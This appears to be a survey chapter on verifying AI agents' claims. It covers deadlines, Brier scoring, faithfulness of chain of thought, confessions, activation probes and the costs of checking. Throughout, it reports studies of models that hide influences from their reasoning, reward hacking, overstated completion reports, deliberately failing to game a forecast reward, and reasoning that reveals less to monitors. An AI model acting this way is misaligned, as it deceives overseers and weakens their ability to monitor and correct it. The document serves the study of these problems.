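Runtime verification is the study of how to check a running system against a requirement by observing what it does. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the record event by event and returns "true", "false" or "inconclusive". It returns "true" only if the requirement will hold however the run continues, and "false" only if the requirement will fail however the run continues.

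Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. They distinguish two kinds of property:

- **Safety:** every run that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it. "No export will ever take more than two seconds" is a safety property, because one slow export breaks it for good.
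- **Liveness:** every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The backlog of exports will clear at some point" is a liveness property, because however long the backlog has lasted, it could still clear tomorrow.

"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "The old export will keep working until the new one takes over" combines the safety property that the old export won't stop before the new one takes over with the liveness property that the new one will eventually take over.

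A liveness claim is one that a finite record can't refute. Such a record can confirm some liveness claims but not others. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a property a "guarantee" if a finite record can always confirm it when it is true.

| Claim | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No export will ever take more than two seconds | Yes | No |
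| The backlog will clear at some point | No | Yes |
| The next export will take under two seconds | Yes | Yes |
| The old export will keep working until the new one takes over | Yes, if it stops too early | Yes |
| Exports will always speed up again after a slowdown | No | No |

No finite record can settle the last claim, because the current slowdown may end tomorrow and another may begin the day after. Bollig credits Pnueli and Zaks (2006) with the general definition of monitorability. A property is monitorable if, after every finite record, some continuation would settle it. The first four claims in the table are monitorable, but that doesn't guarantee a verdict. If no export is ever slow, a monitor for the first claim will output "inconclusive" forever.

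Claims that no record can settle are common in practice. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built monitors for 97 requirements from a public collection of real specifications. For 43 of them (44 in a later passage), the monitor could only ever return "inconclusive".

A claim that something will eventually happen becomes refutable when it has a deadline. "The backlog will clear by noon on Friday" is false if there is still a backlog then. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that such claims behave much like safety properties because time always moves forward. An end date also makes it possible to confirm that something never happened within the period. For example, a complete log for January can confirm that no export that month took more than two seconds. A claim that 99% of January's exports will meet that limit usually can't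 be settled until the end of the month, because later fast exports can make up for early slow ones.

### Evidence before the date arrives

Knowledge about a system can verify or refute a claim when the record alone is not enough. In one of Bollig's examples, every run contains either one error or one success signal, but not both, so a monitor that detects the success signal can rule out a future error.

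Companies that can't wait a month rely on similar reasoning, but with less certain assumptions.

| Early substitute | What the checker does | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Load test | Sends artificial exports to a copy of the system at the expected rate | Real exports will resemble the artificial ones, and the live system is as fast as the copy |
| Staged release | Gives the new code to 5% of customers first | These customers resemble the rest, and any problem would appear at that load |
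| Simulation | Runs a model of the system and its users | The model reacts as the real system and users would |

Simulations can make plans look too good. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this by using a language model to simulate the board game Diplomacy. An agent's plans looked more successful in the simulation than when replayed in the real game engine. When the agent could choose among more candidate moves, the predicted gain from its choice rose but the real gain didn't. One would expect this if the top-ranked candidate is often the one the simulator overrates most. For the same reason, an agent that simulates ten fixes and reports the best predicted export time will probably report a time that is too short.

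Another substitute is a model trained on past changes. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, used data from Amazon's Prime Video and a public dataset to predict which code changes were risky. The best model found 83% of the risky changes on average, and its F1 score of 0.81 implies that roughly a fifth of its alarms were false. Code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a language model, tuned on past diffs, that scores how likely a change is to cause an outage. A company can use the score to block the change, require more review or only warn the developer. Both methods assume that new changes will fail in the same ways as old ones, which is less certain if agents now write most of the code.

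### Scoring stated probabilities

If an agent is 90% confident that exports will stay fast and they don't, the forecast isn't necessarily wrong, since such failures should happen one time in ten. A checker therefore needs to score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a fix a 90% chance pays 0.81 if it fails and 0.01 if it works. With a forecast of 60%, it pays 0.36 or 0.16.

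Suppose an agent makes ten predictions and six come true. If it gave each one 90%, its average score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If it gave each one 60%, the average is 0.24. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. An agent therefore does best by stating the probability it actually believes. A reward for correct predictions alone lacks this property, because, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, it doesn't penalize overconfidence.

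### How well agents forecast their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read files but not run code. The table gives its average forecasts before the work, after the work, and after the work when it was told to look for bugs first.

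| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | After looking for bugs | Brier score, forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.36 |

An agent that always answered 50% would score 0.25, better than any of these forecasts, including those made before the work or after looking for bugs.

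Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help the agents predict whether it would work. For all three models, forecasts made beforehand were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made after seeing the patch, though the differences weren't statistically significant. In one case, the agent first forecast a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the name of a particular browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

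Forecasts during the work weren't much better. Opus 4.5's average predicted chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on those it failed.

Part of the overconfidence may come from the benchmark, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. But forecasts made after the work exceeded the results by 34 to 55 percentage points, which broken tasks can't fully explain. Agents in ordinary work can also run tests before forecasting, and newer models may be better calibrated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same bias with three other ways of asking for confidence. It concludes that the confidence estimates are useful for ranking tasks but need correction before they are treated as probabilities.

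Agents seem to predict immediate effects better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined steps where a model explicitly predicted how its environment would respond to its next action. The predictions were right 69.9% of the time before training and 78.3% after. These figures leave out steps where the model made no prediction, which may have been the harder ones.

Predicting a running time is closer to the invoice agent's claim. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) reports a test on eight configurations of one language model. Without examples, Claude's predictions were off by about 15% on average, while GPT-OSS's were 89% too low. The best simple statistical model was off by 4%. Eight configurations are too few for firm conclusions, but when earlier measurements exist, an agent should probably fit a curve to them before it promises a running time of two seconds.

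### Training agents to forecast

Training a model to predict a result is fairly simple when the result arrives quickly. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a model to predict how much a change would speed up code for graphics processors, and computed the reward, which included a Brier term, from the measured speedup. The training examples contained only code that ran successfully, so the model didn't learn to predict whether code would work. *WMLLM* (2026) requires a model to predict the consequences of each candidate solution before acting, and includes the prediction error in the training signal.

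Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. The reward compared each answer with the final outcome. In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The model's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. A model that gave the same low number every time would also have a small gap, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to give it. Better evidence is that, among the tenth of early steps at which the model was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model had become better at recognizing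 which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, TextWorld, it did get better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps.

An agent can also influence the outcome it forecasts. Suppose the reward is 1 − (p − y)² and the agent has a 20% chance of success. If it tries its best and forecasts 20%, it earns 0.84 on average. If it forecasts 0% and fails on purpose, it earns 1. Adding one point for success removes this incentive, because trying its best and forecasting 20% then earns 1.04 on average. Hathidara's training in the live game also rewarded success, and the success rate stayed at about 20%.

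Several projects train models to forecast news events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward once the outcome was known, and *AlphaBet* (2026) applied it to forecasts that an agent makes on successive dates. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained on real outcomes for eight days in a row and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

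One scoring rule in the 2025 outcome-based study gave a missing forecast a penalty of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. A well-calibrated agent's expected penalty is never higher than that, so it gains nothing by withholding a forecast. Developers could treat "This will scale" as a missing forecast and give it the same penalty.

### Late results, other changes and heeded warnings

The developers can't check the invoice agent's forecast until weeks after the episode ends. They have to save the forecast, its conditions and the trajectory until then, and by that time they may be training a newer model. They could instead use old projects whose later history they already know, provided the model hasn't seen that history.

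A late result is also hard to attribute to a particular action. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that if training applies the final outcome to every step, it can reinforce useless steps in successful runs and suppress useful ones in failed runs. Over a month, other people's changes make attribution harder. If the company buys a faster server on January 10, exports may stay under two seconds despite a poor fix. Running the old and new code on the same server would help separate the two effects, but few companies will do this for every prediction.

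Warnings are even harder to score, because people act on them. Suppose the agent says there is a 90% chance that exports will time out at the end of the month, and the company adds a database index to prevent it. If the exports then run smoothly, the agent gets a penalty of 0.81 under a simple Brier score, even though the warning may have been right. Training on such scores would discourage useful warnings.

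An agent that predicts a failure should state the condition, such as "If nobody adds an index, there is a 90% chance that exports will time out." If someone adds the index, the prediction goes unscored. But scoring only the warnings that people ignored would give a biased sample, because people are more likely to ignore implausible ones. In a sandbox, developers can avoid this bias by running the same month's exports on two copies of the system, one with the index and one without. They then score the warning on the copy without the index, whether or not anyone heeded it.

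## Claims about the agent's own reasoning

When the invoice agent reports "I chose this fix because it is the least invasive", it makes one claim about the code and another about itself. A checker can test the claim about the code by counting the lines and files that each alternative fix would change. But even if this fix is the least invasive, the agent may have chosen it for another reason, for instance because it was the first to make a failing test pass.

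How much a trajectory can settle depends on what the agent claims about its thinking.

| Subject of the claim | Invented example | What the trajectory can show |
|---|---|---|
| An action | "I double-checked the total" | Usually whether a second calculation took place |
| The information the agent had | "Nothing I read mentioned month_end.py" | Whether that name was in the model's input, but not whether the model took it into account |
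| The reason for a choice | "I chose this fix because it is the least invasive" | Hardly ever more than whether the reason fits the rest of the record |

When an agent claims to have double-checked something, there is normally a matching tool call in the log. But if the agent redid a calculation in its written reasoning and the harness didn't save that text, no one can confirm or refute the claim.

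To check a claim about what information the agent had, the checker needs the exact input the model received at each step. A long session may not fit into the input, so some harnesses drop or summarize older text. A search result that named month_end.py could then be in the log but missing from the input when the agent chose its fix. The input also leaves out what the model learned in training, so an agent that never opened a public style guide may still know its rules.

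### Why written reasoning is not a transcript

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It is better evidence of why the agent made a choice than an explanation in the final report, because the agent wrote it before choosing and it may have influenced the choice. But the model computes every word from long lists of numbers, called activations, and other parts of the input can affect the choice without appearing in the text.

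Researchers demonstrated this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentioned it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They put a bias into the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or an answer that an expert supposedly favored. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

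Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

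Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered a question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as influential and used a judge model to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted answer | Hint acknowledged |
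|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently better.

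These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. A second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the target answer to the first position. The models still switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the table's first row were accidental, the reasoning in those runs correctly omitted the hint, and 35.5% is too low.

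Comparing the reasoning with the final answer is more relevant to agents' reports. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the data don't establish this, because the prompt asked only for one answer and a short reply need not discuss influences. Still, someone who reads only the final message can miss influences that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

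For the newest proprietary models, the developers' evidence is about how much the reasoning reveals in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to contain incriminating information. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Neither finding can be compared with the 25% from 2025, but both suggest that the written reasoning now leaves out more of what determines an answer.

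### Changing the alleged reason

If the invoice agent chose the rounding fix because it was the least invasive, it should choose differently when another fix is less invasive. To test this, the checker restores the state just before the choice and makes a second version of the code in which a different fix would change fewer lines. The agent then chooses 30 times in each version. A drop from 27 choices of the rounding fix in the original version to 4 in the second would show that the size of the change affected its choice. If the count is 27 in both, size probably had little to do with it.

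*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates such experiments. The software looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, makes various edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, which indicates that the original names had caused the error.

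Another model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Someone who had read only the log might have mistaken the invented name for deception.

An investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about one or two dollars in model use. It can show that a factor influenced the choice, but not that it was the only reason. An edit may also change several things at once, so it may be unclear which one mattered. If the agent had two reasons that were each enough, removing one doesn't change the choice. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the measured outcomes as reliable, but not the explanations their software builds from them.

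They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. The models improved, even on prompts from a source they hadn't been trained on. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words had mixed results. Earlier training of this kind mostly used planted hints, which can exaggerate progress. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

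### Comparing the report with earlier reasoning

Reading the agent's reasoning from before the edit takes less work than running experiments. If the agent wrote, "The user suspects rounding, so I'll start there," that suggests a different reason from the one in its report. If it never considered a second fix, "least invasive" is unsupported because the agent had nothing to compare the first fix with. If it weighed three fixes and picked the smallest, the report matches the earlier reasoning. This is only moderate evidence, since the same model wrote both and may have copied its reason from one into the other.

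The checker should read the reasoning alongside the user's instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source when the task requires it. For sources in the "opposing" category, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. Such reasoning looks responsible to anyone who doesn't know that the task was to follow the source. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning the departure in its reasoning. But when a model explicitly reasoned that it should follow the source, it almost always did, so the reasoning still helped predict the model's behavior.

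### Asking for an admission

A checker can also ask the agent whether it took shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to answer this question in a separate "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties.

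During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it admitted that the sentences didn't have the required lengths.

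Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the probability that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This figure covers all answers, including those that broke no instruction, so the share of violations that went unconfessed can be higher. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse while the judge's scores for them rose, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. In *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubts that this will last. They argue that a confession that nothing went wrong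 is as hard to verify as the original answer, so a model that can predict which false statements the judge will accept has little reason to be honest.

OpenAI found that nearly all the failures to confess came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. It describes the work as a small proof of concept. Asking for disclosure can also work without special training. In Ghosh's tests, the agents admitted all 55 of their special cases when asked for a final report. But a confession mainly covers whether the agent followed its instructions, so an agent can admit that it hard-coded a test result and still give the wrong reason.

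### Reading internal activity

Researchers who can read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, don't have to rely on its words. They commonly use a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize something from the activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes applied before a model has written any reasoning match a monitor that reads the full reasoning at predicting whether the model will use a planted hint. So the activations often contain this information before the model writes an explanation.

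Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, used a probe to predict whether an agent's final report would overstate what it had completed. For each run, they combined the activations from three points into one list,

z = [first step; weighted average of the last few steps before the report; final step],

and computed the risk of an overstated report as

σ(w · z + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability. They used 3,210 runs by three small open models. In some runs the agent could finish the task, while in others it couldn't get the file or source it needed. People read the reports from the impossible tasks and marked those that claimed completion anyway, 940 in total.

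On new tasks of the same types, the probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best judge model. Its F1 score was 0.79 to 0.80, compared with 0.70 to 0.77. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, so current models might match the probe.

The probe's score may overstate its accuracy. Every overstated report came from an impossible task, while the accurate reports included successes on possible tasks, so the probe could score higher by detecting which tasks were impossible. Leaving out the first step, which comes before any tool has returned a result, lowered the AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.89, so part of the signal seems to come from the task or the wording of the prompt. A stricter test would use only impossible tasks and measure how well the probe separates overstated reports from honest admissions of failure.

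Using the probe still reduced the share of overstated reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points. When the estimated risk passed 50%, the harness prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct its report. For Qwen3-8B, under a prompt telling it not to give up, this intervention reduced the share from 80.9% to 19.7%. Replacing that prompt with a request for honesty, without using the probe, reduced it to 33.1%.

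A risk score doesn't explain why the agent overstated its work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an attempt to put a model's activations into words. One model describes an activation in text, and a second reconstructs the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down, and other methods supported the finding. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

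In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trace how concepts pass through a model's layers as it writes each word. They then train a classifier on these traces to detect unfaithful reasoning.

Such tools haven't yet helped much to explain why a model behaves as it does. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model the record of a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. None of the three tools they tested for reading activations, including the one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but seldom the connection between them. For edits that did change the behavior, the descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Three of the four researchers had also helped develop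 the description method, so they had no obvious reason to underrate it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made it a priority to monitor models for misbehavior that their written reasoning doesn't reveal. Lindsey says that reading a model's outputs and reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

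### Useful evidence that can be wrong

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should monitor written reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior, although some will go unnoticed. This monitoring can work even if the reasoning omits some causes of a choice, as long as it reveals the dangerous ones often enough. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That reasoning would be much more useful to an overseer than its overall acknowledgment rate suggests.

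On the other hand, people may rely on the text when it reveals little. The rate below 2% that Chen and colleagues found is the most worrying figure here, because those models had learned to exploit hints through the kind of training that developers also use for agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

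An agent can give a wrong explanation without lying, because it may not know what influenced it. Gemma, for example, gave no sign of noticing that the parameter names had misled it. Xu and colleagues likewise treat an overstated report as a mismatch with the trajectory, not as evidence of an intent to deceive. To call the invoice agent's explanation a lie, a checker would need evidence that the agent had the real reason available and gave a different one.

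The agent could avoid most of the difficulty by reporting the comparison instead of the motive, for example "I considered two fixes. This one changes three lines, and the other would change about sixty." A checker can look for both fixes in the earlier reasoning, count the lines the first one changed in the diff, and estimate the number for the second by writing it.

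## What checking costs and what a training reward can use

A checker can verify "I ran the migration" by reading one log entry. Testing whether an agent chose a fix because it was the least invasive is more work, and the checker may have to restore a saved state and let the agent choose 60 times. A company can't run every possible check on every report, and a developer who trains an agent needs verdicts on many thousands of reports, so both have to decide which checks are worth running.

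### The cost of each kind of check

A check can require computation, waiting time, access to systems and human attention, and it can also do harm. The table compares these requirements and harms for the invoice report. Entries marked "est." are rough guesses for a small company, and the other figures come from studies and incidents.

The figure for web pages comes from *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model-based verifier that inspects an application after the agent has finished. The verifier makes tens of model calls per check and costs about ten times as much as a judge that assesses the run in a single call.

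| Claim | Computation and waiting | Access | Human attention | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran the migration" | Under a second (est.) | Tool-call log | A minute (est.) | None |
| "I changed only export.py and its test" | Seconds (est.) | Snapshot from before the run | Minutes (est.) | None |
| "All 212 tests pass" | Minutes per run (est.) | Code and a clean machine | Minutes, more if the agent changed tests (est.) | Tests may write to a live database |
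| "The invoice page shows the new total" | Tens of model calls | User account or database | A minute (est.) | A wrong click changes data |
| "I emailed the finance team" | Seconds (est.), plus delays of up to two hours in Li's simulation | Mail provider's records | Minutes to request them (est.) | A test message reaches real people |
| "I reviewed all 40 files" | Seconds to list the files read (est.) | Complete log | Hours to repeat the review (est.) | None |
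| "Nothing else calls the old function" | Seconds for a text search (est.) | All the code | Hours for code that tools can't follow (est.) | None |
| "The rounding change fixed the export" | Three runs, or 97 to 470 in Cleve and Zeller's debugger case | A copy that someone can reset | An hour (est.) | The fault returns if someone tests on the live system |
| "The migration can be rolled back" | About 18 hours for GitLab's real recovery | Backup and a separate system | Half a day (est.) | A careless restore overwrites good data |
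| "Exports will stay under two seconds next month" | Up to two months | Server log for the period | Minutes at the end (est.) | A load test slows the live system |
| "I chose this fix because it is the least invasive" | 5 to 15 experiments, or $1 to $2, in Karvonen and colleagues' study | The model and the saved state | Minutes (est.) | None |

Extra computation can improve accuracy. On desktop tasks, the VeriCUA verifier accepted 13.9% of failed runs, while the single-call judge accepted 27.9%. Sun and colleagues also try to prevent their checks from doing harm. On a live machine, the verifier can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and the software compares the stored data before and after each check. The verifier reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen.

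Human attention is harder to get. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for runs in which a model had cheated to raise its score. Staff first inspected runs with unusually high scores. They then read every run in three groups of tasks and found many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low.

A longer report also needs more checking for the same level of assurance, even if it contains no more mistakes. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a checker must sample if half of all reports are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. For at least 80% of the reports that pass to be clean, the checker must sample 5 claims in a report of 10, but 40 in a report of 80. For at least 90%, the checker must sample 7 and 53.

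### The generation-verification gap

People often assume that checking a result is easier than producing it. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" both for this difference in difficulty and for a gain in accuracy.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as a gain in accuracy. One model, f, writes many answers to a question. A second model, g, which may be the same model, scores them, and the better-scoring answers then get more weight:

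gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here J is the average quality of the answers (such as the share that are correct), û_g is the score from g, and w turns scores into weights. Suppose f generates 128 answers and half are correct. If g keeps 80 of them and 56 of those are correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

The gap can be zero or negative. With nearly every scoring method, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B gained nothing from judging their own answers to math questions. The gap widened with a more capable verifier and narrowed with a more capable generator. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers selected from the models' own output, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds. All their models date from 2024 or earlier.

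*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler criterion. The gap is positive if the answer a verifier picks from several is right more often than a single answer would be. Even taking the most common answer can meet this criterion, and it did on three of the study's test sets.

These definitions measure accuracy but leave out how much work checking takes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) separates two differences between doing a task and checking it, one in difficulty and the other in a single model's accuracy. It infers that the difference in difficulty is large for web navigation, because a checker can look at the final screen without repeating the steps. The difference is small for judging whether an image fits a description, which takes much the same understanding as making the image.

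*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, including programming tasks. By contrast, when Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts in *The Future of Facts*, the models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. But after further training on a changed fact, models could accept both the old answer and the new one. An agent that checks a setting from memory could make the same mistake, so it should read the file instead.

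### When checking costs more than the work

A log lookup takes seconds, while the migration it confirms may have taken an agent an hour to write and run. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that in difficult web searches, checking an answer usually took fewer tool calls than finding it, and that the difference was larger for harder questions.

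When an agent says "I reviewed all 40 files", a checker can easily confirm that it opened each one. But if the agent claims it found every defect, the checker has to review the files again, which can take as much work as the first review, or more. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. The paper offers no measurements, and the comparison probably depends on how well the reviewer knows the code.

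The gap between the effort of making a change and the effort of checking the claim about it is often largest for causal claims. An agent can write the one-line rounding change in a minute, but isolating its effect takes at least three runs of the export, and many more if the fault is intermittent.

Preparation can make a claim much easier to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a math competition, where anyone with the answer key can mark a solution at once. For agents, the equivalent is saving a snapshot and turning on an independent log before the run. Both take little effort in advance, and a checker often can't recreate them afterward.

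### A rule for choosing checks

A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the claim is false, d is the probability that the check catches a false claim, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. With p = 0.1, d = 0.9 and L = $200, the check is worth up to $18. Among 1,000 such claims, 100 would be false and the check would catch 90, which saves $18,000 in all.

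At $18, rerunning the invoice tests is clearly worthwhile, but a two-hour review at $60 an hour isn't. If a false claim about rollback could cost the company $100,000, the same probabilities would justify spending up to $9,000 on a restore drill.

The inputs are usually guesses, but the SWE-chat study offers a starting point for L. Handling a false or unsupported claim took an average of 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, more than twice the median, and a tenth of the cases took over 32 minutes. The rule should use the average because the few long cases account for much of the total loss. Even the average understates L, since it leaves out users' time and the damage from false claims that nobody noticed. No single value of p fits every kind of claim. In OverclaimBench's long reviews, for example, at least half of the agents' claims of full coverage were false.

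The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly flags a true claim with probability a, and each false alarm costs F to investigate, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × a × F.

With a = 0.2 and F = $50, false alarms cost an average of $9 per claim, so the check is worth $9 instead of $18. METR reports a very high false-positive rate for both of its methods of finding suspicious runs. People may also act on a false alarm. *BudgetVerify* (2026), a study of financial questions, found that choosing a level of checking for each question sometimes beat always using the strongest verifier. The paper suggests that the strongest verifier can revise answers that were already correct.

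A check is worth less if the claim has already passed another one. If a claim passes a check with d = 0.9, the probability that it is false drops from 10% to about 1.1%, so a second, independent check of the same quality is worth only about $2. The second check is worth even less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap checks first.

Other omissions are harder to express in dollars. The cost c has to include any harm or delay the check causes. The rule also treats p as fixed, but an agent in training can learn which claims nobody checks, and p for those claims may then rise. Checking a random sample of those claims reduces this risk, even when no single check is worth its cost under the rule.

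### An automatic detector for false claims

A language model that compares a report with the log can lower c a lot. In the SWE-chat study, Yang and colleagues built such a detector with GPT-6 Astra. They told it to check reported observations, the source of each piece of evidence, the scope of claimed successes, and explanations. The baseline was the same model, given the same records and a simple prompt to find unfaithful claims.

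The detector had a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The detector's recall on unfaithful claims was 86.98%. The published rates for the 2,356 claims in the comparison imply these counts:

| Result | Detector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
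| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |

In the rule's terms, d is about 0.87 and a is about 0.02. About a fifth of the claims in this sample were unfaithful. If only 2% were, more than half of the detector's alarms would be false at the same error rates.

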